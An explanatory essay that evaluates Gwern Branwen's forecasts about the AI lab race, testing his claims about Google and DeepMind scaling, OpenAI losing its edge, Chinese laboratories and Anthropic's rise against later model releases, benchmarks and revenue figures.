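# Gwern Branwen's judgments on the AI lab race: OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and China

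## Who Gwern is and how his judgments can be checked

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American writer and independent researcher who publishes long essays on artificial intelligence, statistics, psychology and other subjects on his website, Gwern.net. He became known in AI for his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", in which he argued that neural networks would keep getting more capable as developers made them larger. Since then he has often judged which companies and countries were likely to lead the field, in essays, comments on the forum LessWrong and posts on Reddit. He writes as an outsider who reads papers and watches what laboratories do, and he qualifies his best-known claim about Google with "as far as I can tell".

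### From algorithms to compute

Gwern did not believe in scale at first. In the podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern (2024) traced his views to the mid-2000s, when he read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Both held that AI would get nowhere until computers approached the power of the brain, and that researchers would then find the right network design fairly soon. Gwern thought this was ludicrous, because algorithms seemed to him like hard mathematics, and buying a supercomputer would not produce them.

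Gwern's doubts faded slowly. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that a graduate student trained on two consumer graphics chips, suddenly made image recognition much more accurate. Gwern wondered whether it was an isolated success. Over the following years he noticed that models kept growing along with datasets, and that the same kind of network kept turning up in new uses. Meanwhile Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, had been publishing forecasts, extrapolated from computing power, of a first generalist system around 2019 and human-level AI by 2030. Gwern told Patel that the world came to look "more like their world than it looked like my world".

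Gwern called GPT-3 the "crucial test". OpenAI announced this language model, a program that learns by predicting the next piece of text, in May 2020. It was largely an enlarged GPT-2, so if size did not matter, the results should have been dull. Instead, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Other close readers of the GPT-3 paper were unimpressed. In the post *GPT-3*, nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2" and the paper disappointing. Gwern agreed that the model was mainly bigger, but thought its size was what mattered. By his own account, he wrote the essay because the scoffing on Twitter made him angry.

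Patel introduced Gwern as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming, which is fair but easy to misread. Gwern admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 had surprised him, because he had expected a smaller model and thought the gains from size were already tapering off. He knew of nobody who had predicted the result quantitatively. But he read the evidence correctly within months of GPT-3's release, when many specialists did not, and then drew conclusions about which organisations would act on it.

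### Why conviction is the scarce input

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks grow steadily more intelligent when given more parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), data and compute (the amount of computation used to train or run them). According to Gwern, this happens because they learn to predict. A network learning to predict text first picks up which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and the remaining errors are harder to fix. For example, a model that assigns too high a probability to ice cream melting in a freezer will predict a few sentences slightly wrong, and correcting such errors generally requires some grasp of how the world works. A small network never gets that far, but for a large one with enough data, real understanding becomes the easiest remaining way to improve its predictions.

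GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers had fitted a curve to the prediction error, or loss, of their models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. The formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and 1.24 for a thousand times more compute. The exponent is small, so each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a tenth of the loss, but the curve showed no sign of flattening. Gwern acknowledged that nobody could say which abilities a given drop in loss would bring.

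Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, roughly $5 million in 2020 money, and that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. These sums were large for a university department but small for Google or a government that had built a particle accelerator. If the method was public and the cost trivial, a shortage of money could not explain why OpenAI's richer rivals had not built such a model. Gwern thought they did not believe it would work, and wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

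Money did constrain OpenAI. It had no patron like Google, and Gwern expected its new for-profit subsidiary to be how it paid for larger models. In a footnote he called irresponsible extrapolation, he also estimated that matching human text prediction by scale alone would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. That estimate limits his argument about the importance of belief in scaling. Belief can decide a race when each attempt costs a few million dollars, but it matters less as costs approach sums that only a few organisations can raise, and by then most of them may believe anyway.

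### The organisations and the judgments

Five organisations matter in the account he gave in 2020:

- OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory behind the GPT models.
- Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group.
- DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned and funded, famous for the Go-playing program AlphaGo.
- FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory.
- Baidu, a Chinese search company whose researchers published an early paper on scaling in 2017.

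Four more come into the story later:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind, the product of Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in 2023.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.

The judgments to test fall into three groups by date:

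- 2020: Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to match OpenAI but not the belief, and would not try to overtake it "until it's too late". Chinese AI "may be overestimated".
- May 2022: in a follow-up two years after GPT-3, Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, rated China "overrated probably" and the United States "still underrated". He also expected the big technology companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models.
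- June and November 2024: OpenAI might have lost its edge to Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories would go on following American ones. The writings of that year listed by Gwern, in *‘AI scaling’ directory*, include an essay with the title "Is OpenAI OK?".

### What would count as right

Almost none of these statements includes a probability, so the usual scoring rules for forecasters can't be applied. Those rules give a correct forecast a better score if it was made at 90 per cent than at 60, and "probably" could mean either. Several statements also lack a deadline. A critic can call "too late" false as soon as Google builds a large model, while a defender can maintain it for as long as Google trails.

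"Overrated" is hard to check for a different reason, because it compares China with other people's opinion of China. The word could be right even if Chinese laboratories did rather well, provided that most observers in 2022 expected them to do better. Anyone who scores it as a forecast that China would fall behind is scoring a stronger claim than he made.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores an old debate about whether AI would improve itself explosively, identifies two dangers in judging a public figure's record: picking out unusually good or bad predictions, and having no baseline for comparison. It partly addresses these by sticking to a single document. Gwern's 2022 follow-up suits that approach best because he wrote it on one occasion, with a two-year horizon, and covered topics from video generation to a war over Taiwan. His statements about AI labs are scattered over several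 years and are easier to cherry-pick.

The simplest baseline forecast is that whoever is ahead stays ahead. American laboratories led in 2020 and 2022, so anyone using that baseline would also have expected Chinese ones to trail, and Gwern earns modest credit if they did. His claim about Google was bolder, because a naive observer would have backed the company with the most researchers and computers. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which scores a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly rates each prediction on how surprising it was as well as whether it came true.

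The word "leading" is also ambiguous, since it can mean having the best model, being first with a new method, or having the most users. A company can lead in one of these senses but not the others. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the company an enormous lead in users, but in the later notes to his follow-up Gwern described it as a somewhat improved version of an existing OpenAI model with a more convenient web page. A fast follower, an organisation that soon reproduces what a leader has shown to work, can come close to the best model without having been first at anything. Checking the claim about Chinese laboratories therefore requires evidence about who originated which methods, as well as test scores.

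Even the best model can be hard to identify at the time. According to *Is the scaling race finally on*, DeepMind had matched or surpassed GPT-3 by December 2020 with a model called Gopher, which it disclosed only later. In a footnote to the 2020 essay, Gwern wrote that only unpublished work inside the top laboratories matters for predicting progress, and that a new research paper is already more than six months behind it. But he relied on published models himself when he observed that, as of 26 October 2020, no rival had gone beyond the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He was counting dense models, which use all their parameters on every input, and he could count only those that companies had chosen to announce.

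The most convenient way to compare released models is a composite index, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm tests each model on skills such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, and combines the results into one number. This makes it harder for a developer to look good by excelling at a single task, but it also hides differences between models. A model that scores 80 and 40 on two equally weighted tests ties with one that scores 60 on both. The ranking also depends on which tests the firm includes, and when it replaces old tests with harder ones, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Such an index helps check claims about who has the best public model, but not claims about who invented the method behind it, how many people use it, or what a laboratory has not released.

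### Later edits and later grades

Gwern revises his pages for years, so the date at the top of an essay does not show when he wrote a given sentence. Some changes are easy to spot. In the 2020 essay, he asks whether GPT-3 will set off an arms race towards vastly larger systems, and a bracketed editor's note dated 19 October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." Other changes are not bracketed, such as the reference in the same essay's introduction to *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. The follow-up's heading has also changed, though Gwern still lists it in *‘forecasting’ directory* as "GPT-3 2nd Anniversary & Looking Forward 2 Years".

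The most misleading case is a line about Britain in the follow-up. In 2022 he joked that "UK" was a typo for "USA". Google forced Brain and DeepMind to merge a year later, and he then added a bracketed note after the joke, citing the merger as support. A hasty reader would think he had predicted the merger.

In October 2020 the blog New Savanna (2020) reproduced part of the essay's introduction, including the attack on AI researchers' forecasts and the closing question, "sigmoid or singularity?" Those sentences match the current version word for word. This is some evidence that the introduction hasn't been changed since then, but it doesn't cover the passages on Google and DeepMind, which come much later in the essay.

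Both a third party and Gwern himself have graded the follow-up. Gwern links to a third-party evaluation of his two-year predictions, posted on r/mlscaling on 4 October 2024, about four months after the two years ended. This was a friendly setting, since r/mlscaling is a Reddit forum on scaling research that he lists among his own projects. In his own bracketed notes, Gwern rated his forecast about timid technology companies "the most important wrong prediction", because the success of ChatGPT panicked them into releasing their models. He added that he did not feel bad about it, since nobody can predict such shocks. That excuses him for missing the date of the shock, but it excuses him less fully for forecasting, without any stated odds, that the companies would hold back. He added no later grades to his statements about China and the United States.

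## The 2020 claim that Google and DeepMind would not scale in time

Gwern first made this claim in a discussion on LessWrong in the summer of 2020. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, had argued that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital equipment, so Jones thought it plausible that one of them would put $1 billion or more into such a project. One reader asked why Google had not already trained such a model, since its own researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Gwern answered that Google Brain and DeepMind did not share the belief in scaling held by OpenAI's leading researchers. He expanded on that answer in "The Scaling Hypothesis".

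### Why he expected both laboratories to hold back

Gwern considered Google Brain "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation. It had built GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each input. Gwern gave it little weight. He thought Google had built it mostly because something like it might end up in Google Translate, and he compared such models to a few hundred shallow networks glued together.

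Gwern thought DeepMind would not scale in time because it believed in what he called a "weak scaling hypothesis". This holds that researchers must first find the right algorithms, in effect copying the mammalian brain module by module, and only then enlarge them. Compute matters mainly because it helps researchers find the algorithms, and once they have an AI as capable as a rat, they can reach human level by scaling it up. Gwern cited as evidence DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and Agent57, a system for playing Atari games that combined many separate techniques. DeepMind had worked this way for a decade, and he guessed that it would need "another decade or two".

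Neither laboratory had a pressing reason to change course, because Google's income and DeepMind's budget were safe. DeepMind could also assume that rivals would struggle to match its staff and private code. Gwern therefore did not expect DeepMind to "bet the company" on anything. OpenAI, by contrast, had fewer people and no comparable patron, and it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it gave up little by staking everything on scale.

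He therefore predicted that competitors would not admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". He thought they could copy GPT-3 fairly easily if they wished, but were "too hidebound and deeply philosophically wrong" to do so in time. The essay's introduction made the milder claim that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy, much less start an arms race. On 26 October 2020 he looked for rival dense models above 17 billion parameters and could find none, which seemed to support his forecast.

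He still held this view in about July 2021, when he wrote in the LessWrong discussion *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?* that others had imitated GPT-3 but nobody had built anything much bigger. He said this was because no one at the relevant companies "truly believes in scaling" or wanted to commit the resources.

### Was it a lack of belief?

Gwern could be right that the laboratories lacked conviction and still be wrong that they would not scale in time, since they might gain conviction within months. The most useful account of the diagnosis is *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023), by Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind employee. He agreed with Gwern that DeepMind had the skills and the money, but he blamed what the laboratory rewarded. DeepMind's famous successes had clear end points, such as winning at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 did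 not solve a problem of that kind, and no benchmark captured what was eerie about using it. A laboratory that measured itself by papers in elite journals was unlikely to spend large sums on work that reviewers tended to reject as mere engineering. OpenAI, by contrast, had something to prove, because in 2019 many people saw it as a company without a clear focus.

This supports about half of Gwern's diagnosis. Both men blame culture rather than resources, but Gwern blames a mistaken theory of intelligence, while Godwin blames incentives. The difference affects how soon one should expect DeepMind to change, because management can change incentives much faster than people give up a theory. Godwin also thought the gamble was real, because it was far from clear in 2019 that better prediction of internet text would lead to such abilities. If he was right, DeepMind's caution was reasonable, even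 though it turned out to be a mistake. But he wrote after ChatGPT had made the answer obvious, and he does not describe any occasion on which DeepMind considered such a model and turned it down.

*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* offers a rival explanation, that DeepMind had deliberately avoided making advanced AI look exciting since about 2016. The evidence is thin, mainly that DeepMind could have done more to publicize AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. But the explanation bears on Gwern's method, because he inferred what laboratories believed from their publications and researchers' tweets, and a laboratory that prefers to keep quiet will look unconvinced when judged that way.

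Some contrary evidence was available at the time. A reader of Jones's post pointed out that Google Brain had built T5, a model about eight times the size of GPT-2, in only half a year and had concluded that size was a key to progress. The reader would not have been surprised if Google had reached a trillion parameters by the end of 2020. Google published such a model, the Switch Transformer, in January 2021. Gwern's rule excluded it because it was a mixture of experts. The rule was defensible, but building a trillion-parameter network still shows that Google cared about size. Gwern himself wrote in a footnote that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had probably kept his old view that growing compute would drive AI.

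The diagnosis looks roughly right for the period before GPT-3, since OpenAI built the model first and its competitors were richer. But it was probably already out of date as a description of DeepMind in October 2020.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

DeepMind had Gopher within about two months of Gwern's October check, but did not publish the results until December 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60 per cent more than GPT-3. It was significantly more accurate than existing very large models on many tasks, especially questions about specialised subjects, and about as accurate as them in logic and mathematics.

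Two more models followed in the spring of 2022. One can compare them all by a common rule of thumb for the compute that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, which agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported.

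| Model | Laboratory | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8.0 |

Chinchilla is the smallest of these models but the most awkward for Gwern's forecast. DeepMind's researchers had trained several hundred models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which meant that OpenAI and everyone else had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used a similar amount of compute, yet it beat both Gopher and GPT-3. DeepMind,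 which supposedly did not believe in scaling, had corrected OpenAI's account of how to do it within two years of GPT-3. Gwern accepted the result at once and used it to forecast in May 2022 that PaLM would be the peak for parameter counts in dense models.

If "would not scale" means that Google and DeepMind would not build models of GPT-3's size, Branwen's forecast had failed by the end of 2020, and outsiders could see this a year later. His July 2021 claim that nobody had built anything much bigger was still true, since Gopher was only 1.6 times the size of GPT-3. But his explanation, that no one was willing to commit the resources, was by then wrong about DeepMind.

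The essay gave reasons to expect this. Gwern acknowledged that DeepMind would "pour on the gas" once somebody had found a scalable design for a hard problem, as it had with AlphaZero and AlphaStar. GPT-3 was that kind of discovery, so his description of DeepMind implied that it would follow quickly, but he forecast that it would not.

The section on prospects also opens with a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" towards it, and that others would then need only a few years. This argument weakens the forecast that Google and DeepMind would be "too late". OpenAI needed conviction because it went first, but publishing GPT-3 removed most of the doubt for everyone else. The forecast could hold only if DeepMind and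 Google were so attached to their own ideas that even a public demonstration would not change their minds.

Readers of Jones's post disagreed about this. One thought an executive could easily ask why a competitor had a capability that Google lacked. Another replied that large organisations turn slowly, and that carmakers could have asked the same about electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years. The carmaker comparison held up better over the first few months than over the first two years. Nobody started a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months, and Jones conceded nine months later that events had fallen well short of those fears. Even PaLM, almost two years later, used only about eight times GPT-3's compute. Gwern was therefore closer than Jones on how fast the large companies would react, but he was wrong about whether they would react.

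### His revision in 2022

In mid-2022, a reader of the original exchange asked Gwern whether he had changed his mind. He replied that both labs had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020". He thought DeepMind had moved fairly quickly, judging by when it started on Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He said he had not really expected otherwise, since results had kept coming after GPT-3.

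That recollection is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. In 2020 he called the same laboratories too hidebound to admit fault in time, and a year later he still wrote that nobody at the relevant companies believed in scaling. Perhaps he meant that he came to expect the change as results accumulated. If so, the remark is true, but he formed that expectation after mid-2021, when Gopher was already finished.

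In the rest of the reply, he did revise his view, and for the better. He now thought the main obstacle was organisational. Google and DeepMind seemed unable to ship products that the public could see, and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could. By the autumn of 2022, seven of the eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 transformer paper had left the company. Godwin later came to much the same view, writing that most of OpenAI's perceived advantage came from how fast it shipped, not how fast it made discoveries.

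### Too afraid to release

In May 2022, Gwern predicted that the big companies would be "too terrified of PR" to open up their models. Gwern expected them to use the models behind the scenes instead, to rank search results or answer questions in safe and obvious ways, and thought that the striking applications would come from start-ups.

This prediction held up for about half a year. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. The striking application did come from a smaller company, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google then reversed course. Its management declared a "code red" in December, and on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

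Gwern's excuse for what he called his most important wrong prediction was that nobody could have foreseen the shock. But he also said the shock might have had to wait for GPT-4, or for the personality of Anthropic's Claude 3, which weakens the excuse. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, both within the two years he was forecasting. The exact trigger may have been impossible to predict, but he named several candidates himself, and any of them would have made the forecast wrong.

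The mistake resembles the one from 2020. Google did fear embarrassment, but it was weighing that risk against the risk of holding back, which was small in May 2022. Holding back became the riskier choice once a rival's chatbot threatened Google's search business. In both forecasts, Gwern described an organisation's attitude accurately enough but assumed it would persist after a competitor's public success.

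### From Bard to Gemini 4

Google's first response was poor. An advertisement for Bard showed it making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Gwern's "too late" would have looked correct that spring.

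On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was merging Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder whom Gwern had singled out as a believer in the weak scaling hypothesis. In a later note Gwern wrote that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had ordered the merger and told DeepMind to build a "ChatGPT-killer", Gemini. He thought this had ended the research on Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. He had expected a great deal from that research.

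Gemini then improved in steps:

- **Gemini 1.0, December 2023.** Google reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. GPT-4 was nine months old by then, and the public could not use that version until February 2024.
- **Gemini 1.5, February 2024.** It could take in up to a million tokens at once, far more than OpenAI's models could.
- **Gemini 2.0, December 2024.** OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, three months earlier. Google followed with an experimental one that month.
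- **Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025.** It went straight to the top of LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of unnamed models.
- **Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025.** It took first place there as well, and the following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own.

Google was a fast follower through 2023 and most of 2024, and from the spring of 2025 it was at times in front. With Gemini 4 it has stayed at or near the top. Artificial Analysis (October 2026) headlined its report on one version "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...". In November the firm ranked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on its Intelligence Index, behind a competitor's model. First place has changed hands often, so any single month's ranking is weak evidence, but Google would not keep reaching first place if it had started too late.

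The claim that Google was "too late" is stronger if it refers to users. "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says" (PPC Land, October 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that month, up from 650 million a year earlier. "DevDay 2026 Recap" (OpenAI, September 2026) gives OpenAI's own total as 1.2 billion weekly users. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the two numbers suggest. Google's delay in releasing a chatbot probably explains a good part of that lead, although Google has been narrowing it with help from products that billions of people already use.

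Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon, another version of the model, to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). A company's account of its own success deserves some caution, and this one does not separate the two causes. Still, it roughly fits what the scaling hypothesis predicts for a laboratory with Google's resources once it had committed itself. Gwern wrote in 2020 that "no amount of money or GPUs" could cure a lack of conviction. A competitor's success eventually gave Google that conviction, and its money and hardware then mattered a great deal.

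## The 2024 warning that OpenAI had lost its edge

In 2020 Gwern attributed OpenAI's lead to its having bet, as a start-up would, on scaling, which others wrongly dismissed. That kind of advantage lasts only while competitors remain unconvinced. By mid-2024 the large technology companies were all training large language models, so OpenAI needed another advantage to stay ahead, and Gwern doubted that it still had one.

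Gwern set out these doubts in comments on 23 June 2024, a month after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company. Sutskever had voted with the board in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, the essay that grew out of those comments, Gwern wrote that he had begun to wonder about the company in 2021, when Anthropic's founders left it.

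### The argument from taste

Gwern thought OpenAI had led because it had "taste", by which he meant roughly the ability to pick the right research idea before anyone has proved it. Its rivals were richer in 2020, but OpenAI had Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and a safety team that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and they bet heavily on scaling just as it began to work. By 2024 most of them had left. Those who stayed knew that management could threaten the equity of anyone who left and criticised the company, so Gwern expected them to keep quiet about problems.

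Gwern saw signs of decline in OpenAI's products. ChatGPT wrote bland prose and worse poetry than Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's models could not count the letters in "strawberry", because they read text in chunks of several letters, and Gwern took the company's failure to fix this old flaw as a loss of pride in the work. These products are weak evidence about OpenAI's research. He admitted that he might be too easily impressed by good verse, and a laboratory can neglect its chatbot's style while its best people work on something else. He also asked what breakthroughs OpenAI had published lately, although he had argued in 2020 that unpublished work is what matters. He made an exception for Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that he said might be great.

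The essay argued that OpenAI could keep growing for years before it missed the next big idea. Once OpenAI had shown that scaling language models worked, following the same path mostly took money, and large companies are reasonably good at spending money. OpenAI had become a large company too, worth about $100 billion. Gwern assumed that OpenAI had settled the design of GPT-5 before Altman's dismissal, but he was less sure that it had enough ideas left for a GPT-6.

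He ended by describing two possible worlds, and thought there were few in between. In one, OpenAI has lost good researchers but keeps outpacing everyone. In the other, it "has already died", like a victim of radiation poisoning, and nobody will notice until it is too late to recover.

Branwen's warning is hard to refute because he set no deadline and OpenAI's revenue could rise whether or not it had lost its edge. But he did make some specific predictions, including that the shortage of ideas would show in GPT-6 and that the people who left OpenAI would do well elsewhere.

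### Does losing safety researchers make models worse?

Gwern also argued that safety research can improve a company's models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as his example. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the model is trained further to give answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety developed much of this method, and it made chatbots useful enough for ChatGPT to succeed. Critics had long complained that safety research speeds up AI in this way. Gwern argued that if they are right, a company that wants better models should hire safety researchers, and one that drives them out is eating its "seed-corn".

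Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 remained of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do, or AGI). Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever. Both went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", so Gwern's word "purged" is too strong for most of them, although OpenAI did dissolve the superalignment team.

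Goldman added that some of the best ways to control existing models had come from AGI safety researchers. This only partly supports Gwern's premise, because a method that stops a model from writing malware makes it safer to sell but not more intelligent. RLHF did both, but it is the only clear example he gave.

RLHF is also an awkward example for Gwern, because his best case of safety research improving models is also what he most suspected had gone wrong with OpenAI's. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, he blamed RLHF for ChatGPT's compulsive rhyming and worried that it was doing other damage that no benchmark would reveal. He preferred Anthropic's variant, in which an AI model supplies much of the feedback. His praise and his suspicion are compatible if the people who developed RLHF were also the most likely to notice its side effects. But the argument then depends on those particular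 people and their curiosity, and it is less clear that safety researchers in general would help.

Anthropic is the obvious test, since former OpenAI staff with safety concerns founded it and it became OpenAI's strongest rival. Its success fits the argument, but it has other explanations:

- **Focus.** According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), OpenAI spread itself over video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, while Anthropic kept improving its models and Claude Code, its agent for writing software.
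- **Coding.** Software turned out to be where businesses spent most. The payments company Ramp tracks what its customers pay for AI, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department.
- **Distribution.** Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported.
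- **Momentum.** Early success brings investment, customers and staff, which make further success easier.

Betting early on coding agents may itself have shown taste, as a defender of Gwern could argue, but taste can't explain success if any bet that pays off counts as taste. I think the evidence better supports a more modest version of the safety argument, that a reputation for caring about safety attracts and keeps good researchers. Nolan noted that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, and that the company warned investors that these employees might leave if they lost faith in it.

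### The tortoise and the hare

One reader on Hacker News thought there was a wide middle ground between Gwern's two worlds, in which OpenAI built something valuable with money, data and solid engineering. The reader called it "more likely than not" that engineering, data and political influence might be enough from here on. The essay's page now reproduces that remark without attribution, so it is easy to mistake for Gwern's own view, but he was arguing against it. He replied that nobody had reason to think the current way of scaling was the best one, and that a company without taste would recognise a better one only after somebody else had proved it. OpenAI might still reach AGI through "inertia" and spending, but not necessarily first.

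The same reader guessed that taste would give a company a lead of two years at most, because Californian employers can't stop staff from leaving to start competitors. Gwern did not dispute the figure. He described how OpenAI might lose, but gave no odds. A $10 billion training run could give disappointing results for reasons nobody there understands, and the company could then hesitate to risk $100 billion on the next one while Anthropic scales up smoothly at better value for money until "the tortoise passes the hare".

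On 25 September 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned, and two senior research leaders left the same day. Gwern thought Murati competent but not critical. He referred readers to his June comments and said he saw no need to revise them. The timing was strange, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 less than two weeks before.

### o1 and o3

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it opened a second way to scale. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute it spent on an answer, so developers could buy better answers with longer thinking as well as with larger models. OpenAI announced the successor, o3, that December. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* lists its scores: 25 per cent on FrontierMath, whose problems take expert mathematicians hours, 88 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science,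 and a rating that would place it 175th among the world's competitive programmers.

o1 is the kind of next big idea that Gwern expected OpenAI to miss, and OpenAI developed it before any competitor had released such a model. Gwern's best defence is that the idea was older than the departures. Rumours about Q*, widely taken to be the project behind o1, date from November 2023, when Sutskever still worked at OpenAI. On that reading, o1 came from the old team's ideas. But OpenAI still had to recognise which idea was good and commit compute to it, and it did both after much of the old team had left.

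In a January 2025 LessWrong comment, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on the 16th, Gwern argued that the main purpose of o1 was to produce training data. The model tries a problem many times, and whenever it reaches the right answer, OpenAI can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model solves harder problems and supplies data for its own successor. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had improved in much the same way. Gwern suggested that this might be why OpenAI's staff sounded so euphoric, and that they might think they had "broken out" by moving from work that others would copy within a few years to AI that improves itself.

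Many readers took this for his own opinion. He added a note saying that OpenAI had not achieved AGI and was not about to, and that he was only trying to work out what its staff believed. In the replies he said he was sceptical about how far the method would generalise, because a Go program can't cheat the rules of Go but most tasks have no such automatic check. He could not see what justified the staff's apparent confidence, and asked whether OpenAI was wrong or knew something he didn't. He also said that Anthropic regularly hired from OpenAI while people rarely moved the other way, and passed on a rumour that Anthropic had an unreleased reasoning model better than o3.

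The comment does not reverse the warning, but in it he treats OpenAI as the company that had found the next method while others, such as DeepSeek, chased it. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario in which OpenAI was already dead. The more natural reading of o1 is that he had underrated the researchers who stayed.

GPT-5 fit the warning better. By the time it came out in August 2025, OpenAI had a serious competitor, and Palazzolo (2025) wrote about the model under the headline "GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'".

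### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same week as Gwern's June 2024 comments. He had thought Claude 2 weaker than ChatGPT but more pleasant to write with, and the new model was both strong and pleasant to write with. Few people would have picked the company as a winner based on its sales at the time. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

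Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue during 2026. In the first quarter OpenAI was still ahead, with about $5.7 billion against $4.8 billion, according to figures from The Information repeated in *The lead that was already gone* (2026). In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Forlini calculated that Anthropic's was roughly $16.9 billion, because the company stated in its filing to go public that third-quarter revenue was 86 times the $197 million it made in the last quarter of 2024. More of Ramp's business customers also paid Anthropic than OpenAI in October, 44.8 per cent against 40.6 per cent, though Kharazian warned that 1 per cent of businesses, mostly in technology and finance, provide 80 per cent of the money.

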